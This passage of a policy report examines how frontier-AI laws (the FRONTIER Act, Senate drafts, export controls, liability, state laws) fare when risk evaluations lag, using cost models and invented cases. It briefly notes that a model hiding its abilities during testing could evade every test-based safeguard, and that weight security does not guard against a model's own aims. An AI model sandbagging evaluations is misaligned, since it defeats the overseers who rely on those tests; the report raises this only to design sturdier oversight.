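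But raising the threshold takes more knowledge than lowering it would. To exempt models between 10^26 and 10^27, the Under Secretary has to conclude that they don't present catastrophic risk, and tests are worst at supporting that kind of conclusion. One clear example of a dangerous model below the threshold would be enough to justify lowering it, and evaluators could sometimes find one quickly, but the bill lets her only raise the threshold.

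### The rival federal proposals

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill based on a duty of care. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and the negotiators had published no text as of 14 September.

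That draft would depend heavily on findings about individual models. Blocking a release requires such a finding beforehand, and a court hearing the developer's challenge will want to see it. Deciding what counts as a reasonable step raises the same problem as negligence. If the final duty covers only "known" risks, as in Rozen's headline, it would not apply to a danger that nobody has discovered yet.

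On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text. These provisions resemble those of the FRONTIER Act, so the outline probably has the same weaknesses. Jacobs says it is built to adapt as the technology changes. A good early test of that would be whether its thresholds can move both up and down.

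Two other federal measures openly depend on evaluation. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* aims to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing". The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025. Congress would also get a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research institute that worries about human extinction from AI. That may be enough time to learn about models as a class, since a year of testing several models could show which safeguards are worth requiring of all of them.

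The other measure is the executive order of June 2026. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, a law firm's summary, explains that agencies must use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Unlike a compute trigger, the order covers a system only if it does well on a test. The order could catch a model like Wren, which the FRONTIER Act would miss, but only if someone tested the model in time and its developer chose to cooperate.

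Advocates of stricter laws also tend to ask for more evaluation. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models. The standards could work even if evaluation never catches up, as long as they require the same precautions for every advanced model. The evaluations could then serve mainly to improve the next version of the standards.

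### Making the dependence smaller

Lawmakers can't avoid relying on class knowledge, but they can reduce the damage when it is wrong or out of date. A review date helps only if something happens when officials miss it or can't reach a conclusion. Under the FRONTIER Act's two-year review, the threshold stays where it was in either case. A stronger version would lower the threshold by a set amount at each review unless officials published a reason to keep it, so coverage would widen when they didn't know enough to justify the current one. Officials would need staff for this, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many rules, licences, reports and reviews the bill already assigns to a single new Under Secretary.

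An indexed threshold moves without a review. It can rise with the frontier, or fall if it targets abilities already known to be dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 that fell by a factor of 2.8 each year would be at 3.6 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^24 after three. By then it would cover many small developers, so it should carry only cheap duties, such as a filter for the worst biological requests. The rate of decline is itself class knowledge, and it is uncertain. If the true factor were 4 a year, the threshold should be at 1.6 × 10^24 after three years, about a third of where the index put it, and a fixed threshold would be 64 times too high.

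A power to designate missed models, like the European Commission's, could cover some of the remaining ones if officials could use it on cruder evidence. They might designate a small model because it matches a covered one on several public tests, or because someone has used it in a serious attack. Such tests take days, and a mistaken designation would be tolerable if the developer could appeal while the duties applied. This would still be evaluation, but it would have a good chance of being done in time.

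Several layers of protection are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model has three safeguards, each of which independently fails to stop an attack 10% of the time. If all three are always on, an attack gets through 0.1% of the time. If all three wait for a test that misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, the failure rate is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1^3 ≈ 20%

and adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would change almost nothing. If just one of the three is always on, the rate falls to

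0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1^3 ≈ 2%

The FRONTIER Act has this problem. Ashdown's framework relies on tests of Heron, the auditor checks whether Ashdown followed that framework, the verifier judges whether the framework is adequate, and the verifier's alarm may prompt an emergency order. A model that hid its abilities during testing could get past all of these safeguards. Weight security and rapid incident reporting would fail for other reasons, such as a careless employee or an unnoticed intrusion. Strict liability, DNA screening and a minimum security standard for every frontier model would add protections that don't depend on test results, but the bill requires none of them.

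## How much precision each design gives up

The designs that work without timely risk evaluations treat a whole class of models alike, so each will burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Whether those mistakes are worth accepting depends on how many there are, how serious each one is, and how much harm happens while everyone waits for better information.

### Rules and standards

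Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as "Nobody may train a model above 10^26 operations without a security audit", from standards, such as "Developers must take reasonable care". Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do that work for a rule before anyone acts, while a court or an official does it for a standard afterwards, case by case. A rule takes more work to write and less to apply, so it suits conduct that comes up often, such as speeding.

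*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) uses "precision" for three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone understands its words the same way, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the outcomes its makers wanted. Congruence is closest to what "precision" has meant so far in this report. Improving one of the three qualities often makes another worse.

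Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. The law could ground every pilot at 60, ground any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish long tables that combine age, eyesight, blood pressure and experience. The first rule is easy to understand, but it grounds healthy pilots and leaves some unfit younger ones flying. The second matches the law's aim, but examiners will disagree about what it means. The tables might sort pilots well, but they would be too complicated to use.

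The US Federal Aviation Administration set the age limit for airline pilots at 60 in 1959, though it conceded that its data did not point to any particular age. Pilots fought the rule for two decades before Congress ordered a medical study. The study panel found no convincing medical evidence for 60, but it also found no test that predicted failure well enough to replace the age limit. Diver concluded that keeping the rule was justified, because there is little point in criticizing a crude proxy until someone has a better one. In 2007 Congress raised the limit to 65, still using age as the proxy.

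A regulator whose evaluations always lag is in much the same position. But another of Diver's examples supports the opposite conclusion. In the 1970s, the official who licensed American national banks received about 120 applications a year and decided them using very vague criteria. Diver thought this was sensible because the cases were few and varied and one central office handled them. Frontier models are also few and varied, so by this reasoning officials should judge them one at a time. That works only if they can reach a useful judgement before the decision is due.

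*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles for frontier AI, supervising companies closely and writing more specific rules as knowledge grows. It assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules, and it accepts that relying more on rules might be better if its assumptions are wrong. If risk evaluation never caught up with AI, regulators would struggle to judge adequacy, and the paper's argument would then favour crude rules.

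### When crude and early beats exact and late

Compare two ways of deciding which models need safeguards. The late rule waits for evaluators and then applies safeguards to exactly the dangerous models. The crude rule applies them from the first day to every model that meets some proxy. Besides the evaluation lag *L* and the period *T* in which a model matters, the comparison needs five quantities:

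- *q*, the share of models that are dangerous;
- *h*, the monthly harm from a dangerous model without safeguards;
- *c*, the monthly cost of safeguards on one model;
- *s*, the share of dangerous models that the crude rule catches;
- *f*, the share of harmless models that it burdens.

Assume that safeguards remove all the harm while they are in place. For *L* up to *T*, the late rule costs, per model,

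*q*[*hL* + *c*(*T* − *L*)]

and the crude rule costs

*q*[(1 − *s*)*hT* + *scT*] + (1 − *q*)*fcT*

In this invented example, 5% of models are dangerous, each dangerous model does $50 million of harm a month, and safeguards cost $1 million a month per model. The crude rule catches 70% of the dangerous models and burdens 40% of the harmless ones. Over 12 months, it costs an average of about $14 million across all models: $9 million in harm from the dangerous models it misses, $0.4 million for safeguards on those it catches and $4.6 million for safeguards on harmless models. The late rule costs $0.6 million plus $2.45 million for each month of lag, *L*, so the crude rule is cheaper once *L* passes about 5.5 months.

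If monthly harm is $10 million instead of $50 million, the crude rule costs $6.8 million. The late rule costs at most $6 million, so it is cheaper even if the finding never arrives in time.

Setting the two costs equal shows what drives the result. The crude rule wins when

*L*/*T* > (1 − *s*) + *f* × (1 − *q*)/*q* × *c*/(*h* − *c*)

The first term is the share of dangerous models that the crude rule misses, here 0.30. The second term is the loss from burdening harmless models, here about 0.16. This loss grows when harmless models greatly outnumber dangerous ones and when safeguards are expensive compared with the harm they prevent.

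| Change to the example | The crude rule wins once *L* passes |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 months |
| It catches 90% of dangerous models, not 70% | 3.1 months |
| It burdens 20% of harmless models, not 40% | 4.5 months |
| The late test misses 20% of dangerous models | 3.8 months |
| Only 1% of models are dangerous, not 5% | Never |
| Monthly harm is $10 million, not $50 million | Never |

The result is "never" in some cases because, as with default safeguards, covering models is worthwhile only if the share of them that are dangerous exceeds *c*/*h*. In the original example, 8.4% of the models that the crude rule covers are dangerous. That is above the 2% needed when monthly harm is $50 million, but below the 10% needed when it is $10 million.

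Those two levels of harm are hard to tell apart in practice. If a $1 trillion disaster has a one in 20,000 chance of happening each month, the expected harm is $50 million a month. If the chance is one in 100,000, it is $10 million. Two careful experts could easily differ by that much, and would then disagree about the crude rule even if they agreed that evaluation always lags.

The calculation is more useful for deciding which duties should depend on a threshold. Under permanent lag, with the other numbers unchanged, a safeguard costing less than about $1.3 million a month should apply to every model, because even models that don't meet the proxy are dangerous often enough to justify it. Between $1.3 million and $4.2 million, the safeguard should apply only to models that meet the proxy. Above that, it costs more than it saves. The $1 million safeguard in the example should therefore apply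 to every model, at a cost of $12 million per model instead of $14 million.

Lawmakers can also combine the two rules by applying the crude one at once and correcting its mistakes when the findings arrive. If the findings take six months, the combination costs $7.3 million per model, against $14 million for the crude rule alone and $15.3 million for the late one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a precedent in American law, which treats any chemical not on an official list as new and bars anyone from manufacturing a new one without a licence. A similar law for AI would cover unfamiliar models until regulators understood them. Under permanent lag, no model would be released from the law in time, and the law would become a default safeguard for new models.

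### Five cases

Averages like these hide which models a design gets wrong. Five invented cases make the errors easier to see:

- A European weather company trains a forecasting model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It can do nothing else and is harmless.
- A ten-person start-up distils a small model that is very good at hacking, and sells access to it.
- A software firm builds an agent system for finding and exploiting software flaws, using models that it rents from other companies.
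- A large American developer publishes a model's weights, and criminals abroad run a copy on their own computers.
- A large developer uses its most capable model only for its own research.

The comparison also assumes specific terms for each design. The compute rule covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The size rule covers companies that spend over $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. The chip rule requires a location check on exported American chips. Like California's, the process rule applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations by companies with revenue above $500 million. Liability is strict, and only frontier developers must carry insurance. The default safeguards are weight security and misuse filters on every general-purpose model.

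| Design | Weather model | Small hacking model | Agent system | Copy abroad | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Burdened needlessly | Missed | Missed, though the rented models may be covered | Covered only until publication | Covered |
| Company size | Rightly exempt | Missed | Missed | Covered only until publication | Covered |
| Chip location | Slightly burdened | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
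| Required process | Rightly exempt | Missed | Missed | Covered only until publication | Covered, if the plan includes internal use |
| Liability and insurance | Pays only for harm | Liable, but hard to trace and unable to pay | Liable, if victims can trace the attack | Criminals out of reach, developer hard to link to the harm | Liable only after outsiders are hurt |
| Default safeguards | Rightly exempt | Covered | Partly covered, by filters on the rented models | Filters removable, unless the law forbids publication | Weights guarded, but not against the model's own aims |
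| Who bears the main error | The company and its customers | Organisations with vulnerable software | The system's targets | Victims anywhere | People who don't know the model exists |

A law that covers only general-purpose models, as the European and Californian ones do, would exempt the weather model, but it would also exempt an equally specialised model that designed viruses. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that systems trained on certain kinds of data may be dangerous in one field despite poor general scores. Regulators could use a list of sensitive training data to tell the two models apart before anyone tested either, if developers declared their data honestly.

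Four of the six designs miss the small hacking model entirely, and there is good evidence that such models matter. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could rediscover 95 real software flaws that AISLE, the security company behind the study, had previously found with AI. The best model found 65 in four attempts. An open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62, and one with only 21 billion parameters found 40. The researchers told the models which files to examine, which made the search much easier, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Even so, a rule aimed at the largest models would leave out a lot of useful hacking ability.

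Lowering the line would catch more of these models but would burden far more harmless work. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated the computation that criminals would need for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of them. Puri also measured the computation needed for ordinary work such as spam detection, call-centre transcription and protein-structure prediction, and each task needed more than any of the campaigns. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop the ordinary work too, so *s* could not approach 1 without *f* also approaching 1. The simulation assumes that models below 30 billion parameters are good enough for these crimes, which Puri admits nobody has fully proved.

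Some lawmakers have considered covering small models and decided against it. An early draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version replaced this clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Companies know at once when a rule burdens them and can lobby against it, but the people harmed by a gap in the rule usually can't lobby to close it because nobody knows yet who they will be.

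The companies may still be right to complain. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a compliance tax, and cites a projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If most of them are harmless, *f* will rise and regulators will have less time for each dangerous model. Maldonado wants a federal agency to define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly. This would be more precise but would again depend on timely testing.

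The agent system is also difficult because its ability may come from several models together. When Simecek and colleagues split twelve attempts among three inexpensive models, they found 70 flaws for $66, while four attempts by the best single model found 65 for $128. A firm that combined rented models like this could build something more capable than anything its suppliers had tested. *Beyond Training* (2026) criticises training-compute thresholds for missing this kind of capability. Default filters help somewhat, but each supplier sees only its own share of the requests. If victims sue the suppliers instead of the firm, a developer may also have to pay for harm caused by a system it didn't build.

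When the copy is abroad, governments can lack authority as much as knowledge. Evaluators can sometimes report before a model's weights are released. American and British government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer, was due to release the weights. But neither government could order Moonshot to withhold them. In October Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it also planned to publish (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Unlike a filter on the developer's servers, this kind of reduction is part of every copy, though someone with the weights may be able to train the ability back in.

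The cost comparison also assumes that late safeguards still remove the harm, which is no longer true once a model's weights are public. In the original example, if the finding came one month after publication, the late rule would cost $30 million per model, the same as if the finding never came. The case for acting before the evidence arrives is therefore much stronger for open weights than for a model that its developer can withdraw.

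Rules based on company size cover the internal model best, because they apply whether or not the developer releases it. Compute rules also cover it if the developer declares the training run honestly.

Combining designs doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. A law with the compute, size, chip and process rules would still miss the start-up's hacking model and the agent system. Default safeguards would do more for those two cases than another trigger based on size.

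How much an error matters also depends on how sharply duties change at the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds divide developers into separate groups. A model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations is hardly safer than one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. If the first model's developer has no duties and the second's has to meet every requirement in the law, the law is probably treating at least one of them wrongly. Graded duties would make mistakes near each threshold less serious.

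### Replacing the invented numbers

Researchers could measure most of the quantities in the comparison, and some evidence on *T* already exists for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, guarding the closed one prevents much less harm. If *T* is four to seven months and the other invented numbers stay the same, the crude rule does better once *L* passes roughly two to three months. AISI tested only hacking, so *T* could be much longer for other dangers.

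To estimate *q*, *s* and *f*, evaluators could test a random sample of released models, including many below the legal line, without time pressure. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as dangerous, for instance giving an attacker substantially more help than the free tools available when the model came out. Suppose they test 400 models and find 20 dangerous ones, 14 of them above the line, and 152 of the 380 harmless models are also above it. Those results would give the example's values of 5% for *q*, 70% for *s* and 40% for *f*.

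With only 20 dangerous models, however, the true value of *s* could plausibly be from 48% to 86%, and the crude rule would start to do better somewhere between 3.6 and 8.1 months. To narrow these ranges, the evaluators would need a larger sample, or one that deliberately included more of the models they suspected of being dangerous. They would also have to repeat the study, because compute thresholds become less accurate as algorithms improve.

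Developers could supply much of *c* from their own accounts, since several have already applied safeguards to models that may not have needed them. Regulators could require developers to report the extra computation and staff time. Regulators would also have to ask users what they lost when models refused their requests, because those losses don't appear in developers' accounts.

Monthly harm is the hardest to measure. Incident reports and insurance claims can show what frequent, limited attacks cost, but rare disasters may account for most of the expected harm, and there is no record of them. Officials, however, only need to judge whether monthly harm exceeds a threshold. Under permanent lag, and with the other numbers in the example, the crude rule is better than waiting if a dangerous model causes more than about $12 million of expected harm a month. A $1 trillion disaster alone would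 exceed that threshold if its chance were more than about one in 84,000 a month, or one in 7,000 a year.

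## How much legitimacy each design gives up

Even when a crude rule does less damage than waiting, the developer of a harmless model can ask what gives anyone the right to impose it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave two possible answers in *Governing in Europe* (1999): the people bound by the rule had a say in making it, usually through elected representatives, or the rule achieves its purpose. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added a third answer, that officials followed a fair and open procedure in which they consulted people, gave reasons and answered for what they did. A speed limit set by an elected council normally has all three kinds of legitimacy.

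A permanent lag in risk evaluation mainly weakens the claim that a rule works. A regulator can't show a developer that its model was dangerous, and if no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented one. Evidence about models as a class will still accumulate, but it could take a decade to show whether a law had halved serious incidents. Until then, the rule's authority has to rest mainly on who made it and how.

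That is a weak position. Schmidt argues that giving people a say and delivering good results can each partly make up for a lack of the other, but that good procedure can't replace either, and secretive or corrupt procedure undermines both. Lawmakers who expect risk evaluation to lag permanently therefore have reason to keep burdens light as well as be careful about procedure.

The lag in risk evaluation also makes a rule harder to contest. A developer's obvious objection is that its model is harmless, but nobody can establish that in time. If officials accept clean test results anyway, the rule depends on evaluation again, but if they accept no evidence, the right to object is a formality. It helps to let developers raise objections that officials can check without testing the model, such as that someone miscounted the computing operations, that the model only forecasts the weather, or that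 a cheaper precaution would protect people equally well.

### Drawing the line

Every numerical threshold is arbitrary at the margin. Nobody can explain why 1.01 × 10^25 operations should bring legal duties and 0.99 × 10^25 should not, or why a person becomes fit to vote at 18. People accept a voting age because there has to be one, 18 is within a sensible range, and the same age applies to everyone. A compute threshold can meet those conditions too. A number that has little to do with danger is harder to defend. California raised its revenue threshold partly to address opposition, which gives the public no reason to think $500 million is the right figure.

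European Union law tests such choices for proportionality. A measure must suit its aim and go no further than necessary, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to that aim. The courts apply this test loosely to legislators. In *Fedesa* (1990), the Court of Justice upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals, although the industry argued that science didn't support it. The court would have struck down the ban only if it had been manifestly inappropriate. *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), about an antibiotic in animal feed, is closer to the problem of late evidence. A lower EU court held that authorities may act before a danger is fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical one, and that they first need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow.

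The EU's 10^25 threshold would probably pass, since it is a relevant proxy and a company can try to rebut the presumption. The delay before a company can try again is more troubling. Once the Commission has designated a model, the company must wait six months before asking for reconsideration and must then give new reasons, so the right to ask is no use if the model matters for only six months.

American courts require much less justification from Congress than from agencies. Under *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), ordinary economic legislation can rest on rational speculation without any evidence. Agencies must explain their decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. In *WorldCom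 v. FCC* (2001), an appeals court held that an agency setting a numerical threshold need not find the best number, but must explain how its number relates to the purpose of the rule. So if Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act, it would not have to publish a reason for the threshold of 10^26, but the Under Secretary would have to give one to raise it.

Court review also helps regulated companies more than concerned citizens. A company can easily show what a rule costs it, but a citizen worried about an exempt model has to show a concrete injury of her own, which is very difficult before an accident. Courts will therefore correct overly broad rules more often than overly narrow ones.

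Thresholds based on spending also raise a question of equal treatment, because two companies could train identical models and have different duties. The usual defence is that a large company can more easily afford to comply and that its mistakes affect more people. That seems a good enough reason to require reports and audits, but a poor one for forbidding a company to do what its smaller rival may do.

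### Duties to publish

Required safety processes leave most choices to the developer, but they usually make it publish something, and in the United States that raises a free-speech problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of review for laws that compel speech:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. The law has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
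- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law has to advance a substantial interest directly and demand no more than necessary.
- The most lenient test, named after a case called *Zauderer*, allows compelled commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial, if they relate reasonably to a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

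The first important AI case is about California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to an excerpt from the ruling on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the disclosures count as commercial speech because they help people choose which model to use. But he applied the intermediate test instead of the lenient one, and warned that xAI might still win later. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit appeals court. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from the free-speech organisation Knight Institute, argues that the public needs this information because large technology companies control access to it.

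Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, which made the warnings controversial. The Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children, because it required them to give opinions about harmful content.

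This matters a great deal if evaluation always lags, because experts will keep disagreeing about how dangerous each model is. A duty to publish a view of a model's catastrophic risk, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act require in some form, looks more open to legal challenge than a duty to publish who can copy the weights or how many people must approve a release. SB 53 may be safer than it looks, since each company writes its own framework and mostly describes its own practices. Still, a duty to publish facts about conduct is easier for the state to defend in court, and auditors can check those facts without evaluating a model.

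### Who holds the authority

The six designs give power to very different people. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though a law could change most entries.

| Who decides | Who has a say | Reasons | How to contest the decision | Cost of a mistake to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters, and whoever lobbies | Open debate, but no duty to justify a number | Constitutional challenge or the next election | Members may lose their seats |
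| Agency | Elected leaders, and people who send comments | Written, on a public record | Court review | A court or the legislature can overrule it |
| Court | The parties, and outsiders who file briefs | Written judgment | Appeal | A higher court can reverse it |
| Insurer | Owners and customers | Mostly private | Find another insurer | Pays claims, up to the policy limit |
| Hired verifier | The developer that pays, and the licensing agency | Whatever the licence requires | Hire another verifier | May lose its licence or reputation |
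| Chipmaker | Owners and large customers | Contract terms | Buy other chips, if there are any | Loses sales |
| Developer | Managers and investors | Its own published policy | Outsiders can only sue or complain | Fines, lawsuits or lost trust |

Private decision-makers seem much more acceptable when people can go elsewhere, but compulsory insurance can leave a developer with no alternative. If it may not operate without cover and no insurer will sell it any, the insurers have in effect refused it a licence, and it has nowhere to appeal. Weil accepts that some companies would have to slow down because they couldn't afford the premium, and thinks the system would then be working. That is fair if the premium reflects the danger, but nobody could check whether it did if risk evaluation never caught up. Insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators, and lawmakers could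 build on that.

Hired verifiers have the opposite problem, since the developer can choose a friendly one and the people at risk have no say. Connecticut's new pilot lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers, so at least a public body decides who is eligible. The FRONTIER Act would go a little further by having the head of Congress's audit office report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary.

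Courts can acquire more authority than anyone planned to give them. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 a coalition of online-safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development. The procedure would be good, since a judge would hear both sides and give written reasons, and the losers could appeal. But nearly everyone with a stake in the outcome would have had no say. Three days later, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced a suit alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. This second suit is much closer to what courts normally do, because an elected official brings the case and the judge examines what one company did.

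Emergency powers need the most care because officials use them before hearing objections. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm". The FRONTIER Act would give an emergency power to the Commerce Department, make it the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and require that Congress receive a copy of every order. Giving the power to one named official makes it easier to know whom to blame. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to decide which department had authority.

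### American authority over chips abroad

Officials in Washington decide whether Nvidia chips may go to a data centre in Malaysia, and Nvidia intends to check that they stay there. The data centre's customers, its neighbours and the Malaysian government cannot vote in American elections. The buyer agrees to these controls by signing a contract, but that agreement means less when the alternatives are much worse.

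Allies have objected too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies unrestricted access to advanced chips and limited access for most other countries. Poland was among the countries facing limits, and the European Commission complained that the United States was treating EU members differently. In May, the Trump administration scrapped the rule. Governments that had started planning around it had no vote on whether it was adopted or scrapped.

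Even Americans have few ways to challenge export controls, which are among the designs that depend least on evaluating models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual duty to take public comments and from ordinary court review of an agency's reasoning. Congress made these exemptions because export controls involve foreign policy and secret information. The Commerce Department often asks for comments anyway.

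Supporters can reply that every state decides which dangerous goods may leave its territory, and that people everywhere benefit if the controls prevent a catastrophe. These are strong arguments for refusing a sale, but weaker ones for keeping control of a chip that a foreign hospital has already bought, particularly if the chip stops working when an American licence expires. A later administration could let licences lapse to win a trade dispute.

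Nuclear inspections offer a better model. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects countries under agreements they have signed, and reports to a board on which many governments sit. The treaty behind these inspections is unequal, since it recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, but other countries joined it. A similar agreement on chips could let host countries help write the rules, see location records from their own territory and appeal to a neutral panel before anyone disabled a chip. Negotiating it would be slow, and the countries that most worry Washington might stay out.

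### Acting before there is proof

The precautionary principle, in its strong form, requires regulators to act against a possible serious harm even when the evidence is speculative. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. With AI, blocking biology questions might delay a medicine, and answering them might help a poisoner. Banning open weights might stop a criminal, but it might leave a few companies with too much power. A rule against every possible harm would therefore forbid both acting and not acting. Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest.

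Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, replies in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the principle applies. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face realistic outcomes they could not accept if they choose another option. Sunstein also allows special caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators consider what that caution costs, so he and Gardiner do not disagree that much.

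A filter on instructions for making pathogens fits Gardiner's conditions fairly well, because most users lose almost nothing. A halt to larger models fits them only for someone who cares little about what those models might do for medicine or science. Many people care a lot, so justifying a halt also requires an argument about how likely the catastrophe is.

The opposing principle is that the state may not burden people without evidence against them. American courts sometimes apply it. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court threw out a limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the regulator had cut the limit from ten parts per million to one without first finding that the old limit left a significant risk. The objection to such burdens is stronger if risk evaluation never catches up, because developers can then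 never prove their models harmless.

However, people who live with the risk also bear a burden that nobody has justified to them with evidence, and most didn't choose it. The benzene opinion didn't demand certainty. It let the agency use cautious assumptions as long as some reputable science supported them. Knowledge about a whole class of models could meet that standard. Nobody needs to test a particular model to know that its developer can't recall stolen weights, and that knowledge seems enough to justify making the developer guard them. Halting research or shutting students out of biology should require better evidence, or at least an open vote by an elected legislature that has to vote again before long.

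### Washington and the states

Americans also disagree about which legislature should decide. The White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (11 December 2025) called for one "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 state ones. Until Congress passed one, a task force set up by the attorney general was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, and told agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. It suggested that some state disclosure duties violate the First Amendment, but asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard, which would face the same constitutional tests.

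A respectable argument for a national rule is that developers sell the same model everywhere, so California's legislature in effect governs Texans, who can't vote for it. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has repeatedly argued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

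Federal pressure on state AI laws can work without a repeal. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that a frontier AI bill died in Utah's state senate in 2026 after a letter from the administration. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator, although voters may have had reasons other than the bill. Colorado replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had already repealed the law at the centre of the proposal.

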